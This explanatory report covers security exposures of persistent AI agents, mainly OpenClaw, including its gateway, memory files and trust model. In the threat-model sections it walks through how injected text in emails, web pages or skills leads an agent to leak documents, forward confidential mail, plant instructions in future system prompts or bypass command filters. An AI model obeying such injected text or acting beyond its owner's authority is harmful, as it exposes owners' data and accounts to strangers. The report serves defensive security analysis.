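# Security exposures of persistent AI agents with memory, messaging, shell and browser access

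## What a persistent agent is and how its parts connect

A persistent agent is a program that lets a large language model act continuously on a user's behalf and keeps its state between conversations. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text and then waits for the next question, a persistent agent runs commands, operates a web browser, and starts some tasks on a timer. It stays running on a computer, takes requests through a messaging app, and writes notes that it loads again the next day. People use such agents to sort email, keep calendars, and write code. This creates a security problem because the same program that can reach its owner's files and accounts also reads text from strangers.

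Most of the public evidence on that problem concerns OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the owner's machine. Fortune (2026) described it to general readers as an "always on" digital employee.

### From WhatsApp relay to OpenClaw 2.0

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the first version on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, traced the later names through the project's version history: CLAWDIS on 3 December, Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw on 30 January. The change to Moltbot followed a trademark complaint from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Security reports from that winter use whichever name was current, so "Clawdbot", "Moltbot" and "OpenClaw" refer to the same software. By 19 December, the project's description had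 changed from "WhatsApp relay" to "personal AI assistant".

Willison counted 114,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) when the project was two months old, and 196,000 by 15 February, along with 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors. Cochran (2026) ranks it as the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, published on GitHub's own blog. Stars measure attention, but they are a poor guide to how many people run the software. Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in the same weeks.

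In mid-February Steinberger announced that he would join OpenAI and hand the project to an independent foundation. The foundation now maintains the code. OpenClaw lists OpenAI as a major donor, and Steinberger leads a team there that works on shared product improvements.

OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. Its developers counted 933 contributors to it and more than 16,000 merged code proposals, roughly half of all the proposals the project had ever accepted. Before that, they had shipped 106 releases in 230 days, and they released *v2026.10.1* in October. A laboratory test from February 2026 therefore measured software that differs a good deal from what an owner would install in December.

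### One request, from message to reply

Suppose the owner sends the agent a Telegram message asking for a summary of the morning's email. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) traces the path such a message takes through the program, and OpenClaw's developers describe the central part of that path in *Gateway architecture*.

Telegram is the channel, the service through which the agent receives and sends messages. A small adapter for that channel picks up the message and checks the sender against an allowlist, a list of permitted senders (elsewhere, permitted commands) that excludes all others. The adapter then works out which session, or running conversation, the message belongs to and passes the message on.

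The message goes to the gateway, the central program that authenticates connections and carries messages between channels, model and tools. Each machine has one gateway, which runs all the time. By default it listens only on the machine's own internal address, so nobody can connect from outside unless the owner changes the setup. An installation that can be reached from the public internet is called an exposed instance, whether or not anyone can break into it. The gateway also accepts connections from "nodes" that the owner has approved, such as a phone that gives the agent access to its camera or location.

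Next, the agent's runtime assembles the context, which is everything the model will see. It joins standing instructions, stored memory, the instructions of any installed skills, the earlier conversation and the new message into one long text. If a session grows too long for the model to process, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. This step is called compaction, and it can lose details.

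The model usually runs on a provider's servers. It returns either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a specific function. For the email summary, it would first return a tool call to fetch unread mail. The runtime handles file reads and web fetches itself and forwards shell commands to a separate process on the owner's machine. The result, here the senders, subjects and bodies of the emails, goes back into the context, and the model runs again. This can repeat several times before the model produces the summary, which the gateway and the Telegram adapter deliver.

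Outside text enters in the middle of that loop. The model's input then contains the owner's request and a dozen strangers' emails in one stretch of text. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It is indirect when it arrives inside a page, email or file, as it would here.

The exchange leaves a record on disk. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed a February version of OpenClaw on a virtual machine, copied the disk after every action and compared each copy with the previous one. Each tool call and its result appeared in the session transcript as a pair of entries with a shared identifier, sometimes with a trace of the model's reasoning. With some models the owner sees only the final text in the chat window, so the transcript can contain much that the owner never saw. However, OpenClaw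 does not store the exact context that the model received, which is a significant gap for anyone investigating an incident.

### The files that shape behaviour

An OpenClaw agent's character comes from plain text files in a directory called the workspace, and very little of it is in program code. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists these files.

| File | Contents | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
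| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and limits | Every session |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and character | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions | The owner's private session, not group chats |
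| Daily logs | Notes from each day | Today's and yesterday's at the start of a session; older ones on search |
| Skills folder | Instructions for particular tasks | When the agent has those skills available |

USER.md, MEMORY.md and the daily logs in the table are memory files, which hold accumulated knowledge as text that the agent writes and later sessions load or search. A request such as "remember this" makes the agent add a line to the day's log. The agent can also rewrite the other files in the table, because they all sit in the directory where its file tools work by default. For example, it can edit the same AGENTS.md that it read earlier in the day. During first setup, the agent fills in its own identity file and deletes the file with the setup instructions.

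How a file reaches the model is less settled than the table suggests. Gruber and Hilgert found that the platform inserts MEMORY.md into the prompt, whereas the agent reads the daily logs because of an instruction in AGENTS.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a university research group that ran its own agents, describes MEMORY.md as a file the agent is instructed to read too. The versions or setups may have differed. This matters for security because the model always receives text that the platform inserts but sometimes won't receive text it has to fetch.

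Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in these files, where they affect later sessions. An injected sentence in an email might be gone when the conversation ends if it isn't saved in these files.

OpenClaw keeps settings, passwords and transcripts in a separate directory from the workspace, but its developers warn that the workspace is "not a hard sandbox". A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Unless the owner turns one on, a tool call that gives a full file path can read or write files elsewhere on the machine.

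### Acting without a new message

The owner may not want to ask for the email summary every day. OpenClaw offers two ways to have it arrive unasked.

The first is a scheduled task, such as running a request at 7:30 each morning and sending the result to Telegram. According to OpenClaw's *Scheduled tasks*, the scheduler runs inside the gateway, not the model, and saves its jobs to disk so they survive a restart. A job can run in the main conversation or in a new one.

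The second is the heartbeat, a periodic check-in with no particular task. In OpenClaw's design, as documented in July 2026, the gateway prompted the model every 30 minutes to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it. If nothing needed attention, the model answered with a fixed code word and OpenClaw discarded the reply. At that setting, an agent would run 48 heartbeats a day, and the owner might see none of them. The agent could edit the checklist when the owner asked it to.

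The developers have since retired HEARTBEAT.md. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains that a heartbeat is now a scheduled job. New installations include one by default, a "Proactive check" that runs every 30 minutes, with private notes that the agent can read and update during the run. Older studies that refer to HEARTBEAT.md describe the earlier mechanism, but the exposure is much the same. In both, text that the agent stored earlier can trigger an action when nobody has made a request.

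### What each capability adds

Memory saves the owner from repeating things. It also lets a sentence the agent read on Monday influence what it does on Friday, in a different conversation.

Messaging lets the owner, the person who set up the agent and controls it, reach it from a phone. It also lets in non-owners, meaning anyone else who can send the agent text, such as another member of a group chat. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 15 channel adapters in April 2026, each with its own code for checking senders, and by August TechSpot listed 29 channels. The agent can also send messages. In the developers' own example for version 2.0, the owner's brother asks which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the agent searches the owner's email for the receipt and sends him the answer. This is convenient, but it also means that a single chat message can lead the agent to send information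 from a private mailbox to another person.

The command line lets the agent do nearly anything the owner's account can do on the computer, such as installing programs or deleting folders. Commands run directly on the machine unless they are sandboxed.

Browser access gives the agent the owner's logged-in sessions. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these authenticated sessions as a separate risk. A shop or bank that has accepted the owner's login cannot easily tell whether the owner or the agent clicked the button.

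A skill is an installable add-on made up of written instructions, sometimes with code, that teach the model how to use its tools for a given job. Tools are the actions themselves, such as reading a file or running a command. Anyone can write a skill, and a public registry, ClawHub, distributes them. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the runtime gives a loaded skill the same trust as the operator's own instructions. Installing a skill therefore gives its author, who may be a stranger, a say in what the agent does.

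### One agent, one circle of trust

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and should be checked. In the spring of 2026, OpenClaw's documentation described a design with one trusted operator per gateway, like a personal assistant. By July, its developers had widened this to a team whose members trust each other. People who do not trust each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate machines.

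OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the consequences of this rule. Anyone who can message an agent with tools can use the authority of those tools. By default, agents on the same gateway can read each other's conversations. Shell commands run without approval unless the owner changes the setting, which the developers defend as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that version 2.0's controls for sharing sessions are not a security barrier between users either.

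This design is defensible for one person on a private machine. But the rule covers only people who send the agent messages. Emails in the owner's inbox also reach the model, and no sender check on Telegram applies to the people who wrote them. The developers know this, and they ask owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then what it can touch, and to assume in any case that someone can manipulate the model. They also don't treat prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it gets past some other control, so official counts of flaws leave out much of what worries outside researchers.

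Other products put the limits elsewhere. NanoClaw, a much smaller program, runs everything in containers (isolated compartments on the same machine) by default, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. In a hosted service, the provider runs the gateway on its own servers, and OpenClaw's developers advise giving each customer a separate one. A container limits the damage a misled agent can do outside it, but does not remove harmful content from the agent's memory. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* shows the same identity and memory files inside the sandbox. Nous Research's Hermes Agent also keeps files of this kind, and *Which File Does What?* explains that a saved memory enters the prompt from the next session onward.

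### Advisories, CVEs and CVSS scores

Developers and researchers usually disclose flaws in the program code through an advisory, a formal notice that normally gives the affected versions, the cause, the fix and a severity rating. One from spring 2026, in the open-source vulnerability database OSV (2026), concerns the agent's ability to change OpenClaw's own saved settings. The program had relied on a denylist, a list of forbidden changes, which allowed any harmful change its writers had not thought of. Version 2026.4.23 replaced it with an allowlist, which permits changes to only a few harmless settings. The developers rated the flaw "high" even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable function. They reasoned that the model is "not a trusted principal", meaning that an owner's permission to change a setting does not extend to whatever the model produces.

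Many advisories also carry a CVE, a public identifier that lets organisations confirm they are discussing the same flaw. CVSS rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. The base score, which advisories usually quote, reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow. It doesn't count victims, so a flaw that scores 9.8 may never have harmed anyone.

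## Threat models: how outside text becomes action

A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, where they could get in and what they could do next. Most threat models for persistent agents start from the fact that the language model receives its instructions and the material it is given to read as one text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Instructions and data in one stream

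Web programmers have long dealt with a similar problem called SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form and a careless program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, according to David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025). A model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. The owner's request and a sentence in a stranger's email both affect that prediction.

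Developers try to add the missing distinction between instructions and data from outside the model. OpenClaw puts randomly generated markers around fetched pages and emails, adds a security notice, and removes character sequences that some models would mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. Removing those sequences closes one specific loophole. The markers only make it more likely that the model will treat the enclosed text as data, and OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* calls them "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode.

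A stronger model helps too, and OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends one as the first and cheapest layer of defence. It also cites attack success rates above 80% against state-of-the-art defences when the attacker adapts. An attacker can rephrase a message as often as they like, so even a model that catches nearly every attempt offers weak protection.

In an ordinary program, the code determines what happens, and an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a mistake in it. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that in an agent, the model's output is a control signal, so any text that reaches the model can change what the program does. The runtime can check whether a tool call is well formed and permitted, but not why the model made it.

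Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that has authority an attacker lacks and lets the attacker use it. They can usually fix the flaw, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do. The worst case to plan for is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### The lethal trifecta

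In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow instructions in an attacker's text and send the owner's private data to the attacker. Willison advises removing one of the three. He distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker needs only one attack to get through.

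An agent that sorts email and keeps a calendar needs private data to do its job. Its owner can still limit how much it sees, for example by keeping passwords out of the folders it can reach. But an agent with a memory also collects private data as it works, even if its workspace starts out empty.

Untrusted content is nearly as hard to remove. OpenClaw's channels mostly answer unknown senders with a pairing code, which the owner must approve before the agent will process their messages. This doesn't cover web pages, attachments or the inbox. For outside material, the developers suggest using a "reader agent" with no tools to read the raw text and pass a summary to the main agent. The summary can still contain a false claim, and the main agent may act on it.

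The remaining element is a way to send data out. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection of blog entries, Willison calls this the easiest element to restrict. He praised OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules rather than relying on another model's judgement. Prompt injection is still possible in this mode, and OpenAI's security chief said it isn't meant for everyone.

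Fixed rules can also fail to stop data leaks. Anthropic allowed Claude's web-reading tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited the permission to follow links by building a site where the model's choice of links spelled out private details one letter at a time. The test revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed that permission.

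A persistent agent has many more ways to send data out than a chatbot does, and some of them are the reason people install it. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the messaging tool can by default send messages across conversations and from one chat service to another. Shell commands can also open network connections. The developers recommend an allowlist of web addresses for page fetching but list it as unfinished work.

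It is often practical to remove one element for a particular task, though not from a general-purpose assistant as a whole. An agent that reads strangers' mail doesn't need to be able to send any, and one that books travel doesn't need access to the tax folder. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. A stranger's email could then never cause anything that the owner wouldn't let the stranger do directly.

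Anthropic takes a different approach with Claude Code, its programming agent, which has an "auto mode" that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it on 72 indirect injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that any such check would catch a software package whose ordinary-looking setup instructions call for a second, malicious package. The test results are strong evidence about those scenarios, but a coding session is a narrower setting than an assistant with an inbox and a dozen chat groups.

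The trifecta also covers only data theft. Jin and colleagues list two other aims an attacker might have: redirecting the agent to a different goal and causing destruction. Deleting a folder requires neither private data nor a way to send data out, so an owner who blocks every outbound channel can still lose files.

### Ten surfaces and six stages

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, built a more detailed framework from OpenClaw's published advisories. It lists ten attack surfaces, the places where an attacker can touch the system, and six stages of an attack:

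- Initial access: hostile content gets in.
- Context manipulation: the content changes what the model believes or intends.
- Execution: the agent makes a tool call it would not otherwise have made.
- Credential access: the attacker obtains a password or access token.
- Privilege escalation: the attacker gains wider permissions.
- Impact: the attacker reaches the goal, such as stolen data or a lasting back door.

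| Attack surface | What it covers | Stages at which an attacker can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel input | Chat messages and the checks on their senders | Initial access, context manipulation |
| Plugin and skill distribution | Add-ons from ClawHub or a local folder | Initial access, context manipulation, impact |
| Agent context window | Everything the model processes in a session | Context manipulation, execution |
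| Gateway connection | Logins and roles of connecting programs | Execution, credential access, privilege escalation |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's decision to a tool | Execution, privilege escalation, impact |
| Command policy | The allowlist and approvals for shell commands | Privilege escalation, impact |
| Container boundary | The sandbox around tools | Privilege escalation, impact |
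| Host operating system | The owner's files, shell and network | Impact |
| Model provider interface | The connection to the model | Context manipulation, execution |
| Communication between agents | Messages from one agent to another | All six |

The researchers took five stages from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack methods, and added context manipulation, for which they found no equivalent there. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains ATT&CK, has a separate catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS, which does list prompt injection.

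The framework has two gaps that matter for persistent agents. Its matrix lists only chat messages, skills and other agents as points of initial access, although its definition of that stage includes every external data path. An attack that arrives in an email or web page the agent fetches with a tool therefore has no obvious starting point. The matrix also has no stage for persistence, the period in which an attacker's change remains in the system before it takes effect.

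The researchers' distinction between failures below, beside and above the model's reasoning is more useful than the matrix. A failure below the reasoning is a bug in enforcement, which better code can fix. For instance, OpenClaw's command filter compared the text of a command with an allowlist, but the shell sometimes interpreted the same text differently, so forbidden commands could get through.

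Skills can cause failures that bypass the agent's reasoning, because they give a stranger's instructions the owner's authority before any policy applies. The remedy is to review and sign skills before they reach the agent.

Prompt injection changes what the model sets out to do. The model then requests a tool in the normal way, and the policy check detects nothing wrong. Policy fails when the attacker wants an action that the owner also sometimes wants, such as sending an email. But a rule against all shell commands still blocks injected ones, so Suwansathit and colleagues go too far in concluding that a successful injection can make policy irrelevant.

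Their proposed fix is to tag every piece of text that enters the context with its origin, which the runtime would check before authorising a tool call. OpenClaw already does this in a limited way. Messages from one agent session to another used to look exactly like the owner's, but a fix early in 2026 added a label that distinguishes outside users, other sessions and the system itself. Extending this to everything would be hard, because once the model has read several labelled texts, nobody can say for certain which of them prompted its next call. The cautious solution is to restrict the whole run to the permissions of the least trusted text in it, which leads back to the rule that David C recommends.

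### One email, from Monday to Thursday

Suppose a stranger emails an agent's owner on Monday with a false statement about where to send a certain kind of document. The agent reads the email while preparing the morning summary and saves the statement as a useful fact. On Thursday the owner asks the agent to deal with some documents of that kind, and it sends them to the stranger.

| Step | Trust boundary crossed | Check that could have stopped it |
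|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the email | From the outside world to the agent's tools | A rule that limits the agent to mail from known senders |
| The text enters the context | From external content to the model | A separate reader agent without tools, whose summary the owner reviews |
| The agent saves the statement in a memory file | From one conversation to lasting storage | A block on saving after the agent has read outside text, or the owner's confirmation |
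| A new session loads the note on Thursday | From storage to a session the owner trusts | A source label and an expiry date on every note |
| The model requests a tool call | From the model to the owner's authority | Permission that depends on the origin of the text in the context |
| The tool sends the documents | From the owner's machine to the outside world | A list of approved recipients |

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* lists five trust boundaries: channel access, session isolation, tool execution, external content and the supply chain of skills. The stranger never messages the agent and no skill is involved, so the channel and supply-chain boundaries don't apply. None of the five is at the memory file, which is a serious omission because that file carries the statement past session isolation.

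The best time to intervene is probably when the agent saves the note. On Monday, the software can still identify the statement as a stranger's. By Thursday, the owner's request is genuine, the note is in the agent's own words, and the agent is allowed to use the tool. The note lacks the markers that surrounded the email unless the software copies them. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (Palo Alto Networks, January 2026) criticised OpenClaw for storing web text, owners' commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date.

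Which file the text is saved in also affects whether the agent sees it later. A note in MEMORY.md loads in each of the owner's private sessions. But Monday's daily log no longer loads automatically by Thursday, so a statement saved there then has an effect only if the agent searches for it.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that asking the owner to approve the last step is a weak safeguard. Its researchers slipped one clearly dangerous command into the working sessions of 1,053 paid testers, and Willison reports that only 13.6% of them refused it. People who approve actions all day stop reading them. A list of approved recipients doesn't depend on the owner's attention at each step, although somebody has to maintain it.

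An attacker with access to the command line does not need to work slowly. MITRE (2026) describes an OpenClaw case in which an indirect injection led the agent to run a script that planted instructions in the agent's future system prompts. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server.

### The same email with fewer capabilities

An ordinary chatbot that read Monday's email would at worst produce a misleading summary. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that an injection that makes a chatbot write bad text can make an agent with tools take unauthorised actions.

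Memory delays the attack, so the stranger doesn't have to know when the owner will next handle the documents, and the email can be gone by then. A note on Monday and a request on Thursday would each look harmless to software that monitors one conversation at a time. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more targeted version, in which a stored "preference" has no effect until a particular website comes up in an unrelated task.

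Messaging exposes the agent to text from more people, including some the owner never approved. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* distinguished between who could trigger the agent and whose words the model saw. By default, quoted messages and thread history reached the model even if their authors were not on the allowlist. If an approved friend replied to a stranger's post in a group chat, the stranger's text could therefore reach the model too. The basic configuration also put all private chats into one shared session, although the command-line setup gave each sender a separate one.

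An agent with shell access can do far more damage than leaking a document. Shell access also weakens limits on other tools. Restricting the messaging tool to three recipients does little to prevent a leak if the agent can upload the file with a shell command.

Browser access also exposes the accounts the owner is logged in to. In Anthropic's example, an agent drafting replies to meeting requests opens an email whose hidden white text makes it forward confidential messages before it writes the drafts. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* recommends a dedicated browser profile for the agent, which is the default. The separate profile stops protecting an account once the owner logs in to it there, and most useful browser tasks require a login.

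### Possible paths and unknown frequencies

Every step in the Monday email example uses a function that the software provides, so the path from email to action exists. This is enough to decide where checks belong, but not to estimate how many owners will receive such an email or how often an agent would save the statement and act on it.

Security companies often blurred that difference in early 2026. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, published three scenarios on 29 January. In one, hidden text in search results leads the agent to include secrets in a social media post. In another, a forwarded greeting plants instructions that take effect a week later, and in the third, a shared skill steals data. All three are plausible, but the company reported no tests, success rates or victims. It also compared OpenClaw with a list of ten standard risks for agents and found a problem in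 every category. It conceded that OpenClaw was a single agent, so for the risk of communication between agents it pointed to what future versions might do. That guess held up well, since by April Suwansathit and colleagues were analysing a real flaw in messages between agent sessions. Scenarios can help identify attack paths, but they don't show an owner how likely an attack is.

In a draft document, OpenClaw's developers grade the likelihood of each threat as high, medium or low, without showing counts or a method. They also combine likelihood and impact inconsistently. Credential theft through a skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, yet the overall risk is "critical" for the theft and "high" for the command execution. These grades are best read as the order in which the developers plan to work on the threats.

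Analysts disagree about whether compaction, the summarising of old messages, makes an agent safer. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts it as a protection in its February 2026 threat model because it leaves less room for gradual manipulation. Ying and colleagues count it as a hazard because the summary can drop an owner's safety instruction. Both effects are possible, and only measurement could establish which is larger.

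Long attack paths are especially hard to judge by intuition. If an attack requires five independent events in a row, it succeeds 59% of the time when each event has a 90% chance of happening, but only about 3% of the time when each has a 50% chance. A diagram of the attack would look the same in both cases. Jin and colleagues note that the conditions for an attack also vary with the installation, because injection requires content that the agent is likely to read, and contamination across sessions requires shared storage or weak isolation.

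*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE's analysts mapped reported OpenClaw incidents to the ATLAS catalogue and looked for chokepoints, techniques that attackers rely on. Reported incidents are a firmer basis for choosing defences than imagined ones. But "likeliest" can only refer to the cases that came to MITRE's attention, which were not a sample of the agents in use.

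## Flaws in the code: published advisories and expert audits

An agent contains a great deal of ordinary code, with bugs that programmers can find and fix, even though they can't patch the way a language model mixes instructions with data. Researchers reported hundreds of such bugs in OpenClaw during 2026. The evidence is unusually easy to check because the project is open source, so anyone can compare the code before and after a fix.

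### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

Suwansathit and colleagues drew their ten attack surfaces from 470 advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The advisories came in three waves, with 73 up to 16 February, 150 in the last twelve days of February, and 247 from the start of March to 15 April. The rate peaked at more than twelve a day in late February, while the developers were still merging fixes from previous weeks, then fell to about five a day.

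| Component | February snapshot | Full set, April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connection | 40 | 121 |
| Channel input | 35 | 119 |
| Command policy | 46 | 77 |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 69 |
| Container boundary | 17 | 39 |
| Plugin and skill distribution | 7 | 28 |
| Agent context window | 5 | 11 |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Model provider interface | 0 | 2 |
| Communication between agents | 0 | 1 |
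| Total | 190 | 470 |

The figures in the two columns should not be mixed. The February snapshot holds 190 advisories, although the first two waves add up to 223, and the paper does not explain the difference. Its detailed chapters also present February counts as part of the full set, so one chapter lists 35 channel advisories and another lists 119. The breakdowns by type of flaw below come from the February snapshot.

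The gateway has the largest number of serious flaws, with 7 critical and 47 high, which make up 45% of its advisories. The container boundary has a similar share, at 16 out of 39, or 41%. The command filter gained another 31 advisories and dropped from first place to third only because reports about the gateway and the channels grew faster.

Only 11 advisories concern the context window, where prompt injection occurs. The number is low mostly because the developers' rules don't count most injections as vulnerabilities, so the table is a poor guide to how much injection matters.

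The total is also a poor measure of code quality, because people find more flaws in a program when more of them examine it. OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and more than 80,000 code changes by 26 August, according to Cochran. In OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger calls every CVE against the project "a career trophy" for whoever finds it. He says the developers had published 535 advisories by 30 April and closed an even larger number of reports as invalid. A little-known agent with five advisories might have far worse code that nobody has read. A fair comparison would require the same testers to spend the same time on each agent, and Suwansathit and colleagues studied only OpenClaw.

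### Allowlists that trusted display names

Of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, 13 describe adapters that checked senders against the owner's allowlist using a name the sender could change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service for organisations, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name that the user can edit. OpenClaw accepted a match on either when it checked a sender against the owner's list of allowed users. If an owner had allowed "alice", any user of that server could change their display name to "alice" and command the agent.

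Each Telegram account has a permanent number and an optional username, and the OpenClaw adapter accepted either one on its allowlist. If a friend listed by username gave that username up, whoever claimed it next would inherit the friend's access, even without planning an attack.

The developers had treated access by username as a feature. One of the project's automated tests checked whether a sender on the allowlist could get in by username, and the code passed. The developers fixed this by removing the comparison of names and reversing the test, so that the code now passes only if it refuses such a sender. For Telegram, they also wrote a tool that looks up the usernames in an owner's existing settings and replaces them with account numbers, because many allowlists would otherwise have stopped working.

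Developers made the same mistake in the adapters for Google Chat, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and others. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for identifying senders would have prevented all 13 flaws. That seems right, though a mistake in the shared function would expose every channel at once. Developers would need to fix it in only one place.

Ten more of the February channel advisories concern webhooks, the automatic messages an outside service sends to report an event, such as an incoming call. The service normally signs these messages, but some adapters did not check the signature. BeyondMachines' *Over 60 security vulnerabilities resolved in AI assistant OpenClaw* describes one flaw, scored 7.5, in which the adapter for the phone service Telnyx accepted forged events if the owner had not entered a verification key. The remaining twelve advisories concern adapters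 that wrote credentials into log files or passed on outside content without cleaning it.

### Filters that judged a command by its text

OpenClaw's command filter sometimes interpreted a command differently from the shell, and the developers fixed three such mismatches between 22 and 24 February. The developers treated these as separate bugs, but Suwansathit and colleagues trace all three to the assumption that the text of a command shows what it will do.

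- The shell joins certain broken lines back together, which could hide one command inside another. The filter now refuses any command that contains such a break.
- Some programs bundle dozens of tools, including a shell, under a single name. An owner who approved the bundle once had in effect approved everything in it. The filter now looks for the tool inside and blocks the command if it cannot identify one that it knows how to judge.
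- Many programs accept shortened forms of their options, while the filter's list of forbidden options held only the full forms. It now expands an option before checking it.

Each repair closes one gap, and nobody can be sure how many remain. The paper's more thorough remedy is to run allowlisted commands without a shell, starting the program directly and passing its arguments as a separate list. This resembles the fix for SQL injection. It is less convenient, because people and models often chain several commands in one line.

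These flaws mattered mainly to owners who required approval for shell commands. By default, commands ran without approval, so an attacker had no filter to bypass.

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report the same weakness in a commercial, proprietary coding assistant. Its developers had allowed a short list of commands, banned the dangerous options they knew of and blocked output redirection. Two of the permitted commands, both everyday text and file utilities, could still start other programs through less familiar features. The developers had chosen the commands based on how often the assistant used them in benchmark tests, not on how safe they were.

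### Checks scattered over many components

Suwansathit and colleagues consider it a deeper problem that OpenClaw made security decisions separately in each component. Each component checked only for what its developer had thought of and relied on the others for the rest.

The main example combines three flaws around the gateway. None was rated above high severity, but together they lead from a single tool call to control of the owner's computer. The code for outgoing messages accepted any gateway address, even though the caller might be the agent acting on hostile text. The agent's tools did the same, and the program sent its access token, the secret that proves a connection is authorised, as soon as it connected. Someone who captured the token could then use an ordinary command channel to rewrite the list of approved commands.

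The developers limited the permitted addresses to the owner's gateway and removed the approval settings from the command channel. These are small fixes, and each original decision looks reasonable on its own. The researchers worked out the chain from the patches and do not report running it from end to end.

The sandbox had a similar gap. OpenClaw passed its settings to Docker, the program that creates the containers, without checking them. A harmful setting could give a container access to the owner's system folders or even to Docker itself, which would let the agent create a new container with no limits. The isolation therefore depended on nobody changing Docker's defaults. The fix, which added 691 lines and removed 6, blocks a list of sensitive locations. This is another denylist, with the same weakness as the one the developers replaced in April for changes to the agent's own settings.

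The paper recommends one checkpoint for all requests to run something on the owner's machine. The checkpoint would receive the identity of whoever started the request, the component it came through and the exact action requested. The paper doesn't test this design. Later advisories suggest that the problem outlasted the spring. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw in versions before 2026.6.5 that let a less trusted caller exceed its approved permissions, because the gateway and the connected machine could have different settings.

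### CVE-2026-25253: losing the gateway's token to a web page

The best-known flaw in OpenClaw was in the control page, which the owner opens in a browser to manage the agent. The page took a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address without confirmation, and sent it the owner's stored access token. If the owner clicked a crafted link or visited a malicious site, an attacker could get the token and use it to turn off the agent's safety settings and run commands.

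According to the advisory in GitLab's database, installations whose gateway was reachable only from the same machine were also vulnerable, because the owner's browser made the outgoing connection. This limits the protection that OpenClaw's default setup offers, since the browser runs on that machine and regularly loads pages written by strangers.

depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) appeared on 1 February. The security company's automated system had found a flaw in the code, and one of its researchers combined it with another to produce the full attack. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 8.8 and lists all versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. That is high rather than critical, although SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability Allows Hackers to Hijack OpenClaw AI Assistant* used the stronger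 word.

According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the developers released the fix in late January, shortly before the flaw became public. This order favored owners who update promptly. The university dates the disclosure to 3 February, two days after depthfirst's post.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official entry for the flaw, includes an assessment of 3 February by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA rated exploitation as "poc", for proof of concept, meaning that someone had shown the attack works but CISA had no record of its use. It rated the possible technical impact as total and judged that attackers could not easily automate the attack. The assessment was made two days after publication, so it cannot rule out later attacks, but the severity score and press attention are not evidence that any took place.

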